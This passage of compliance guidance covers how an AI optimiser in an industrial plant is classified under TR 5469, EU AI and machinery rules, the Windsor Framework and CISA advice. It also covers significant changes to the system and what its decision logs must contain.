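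A system's legal classification can differ from its engineering one. The optimiser is at usage level C under TR 5469 because its mistakes can cause demands on the trip, whatever its supplier intended. Its legal status is uncertain, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that a system can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A plant should keep the supplier's written statement of intended purpose and get legal advice before using the system for anything else.

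Changes to a system can also have legal consequences. SRD Rechtsanwälte explain that systems already in use before the relevant date generally face the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining on another year of data might not count as a significant change, but adding write access to an advisory system could. The change record should therefore note whether anyone considered if the change was significant. Whatever the system's risk class, companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

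*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a memorandum by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that the Machinery Regulation is in Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework, which lists EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland. Elsewhere in the UK and in the United States, a plant should start with its sector's existing rules. CISA and its partners say that a plant adding AI must still consider existing critical-infrastructure regulations. They give the example of a regulator that requires a record of how decisions were made, which can be hard to produce for an AI system. A plant under such a rule should decide before the offline test what its logs must contain, because it can't reconstruct missing records afterwards.
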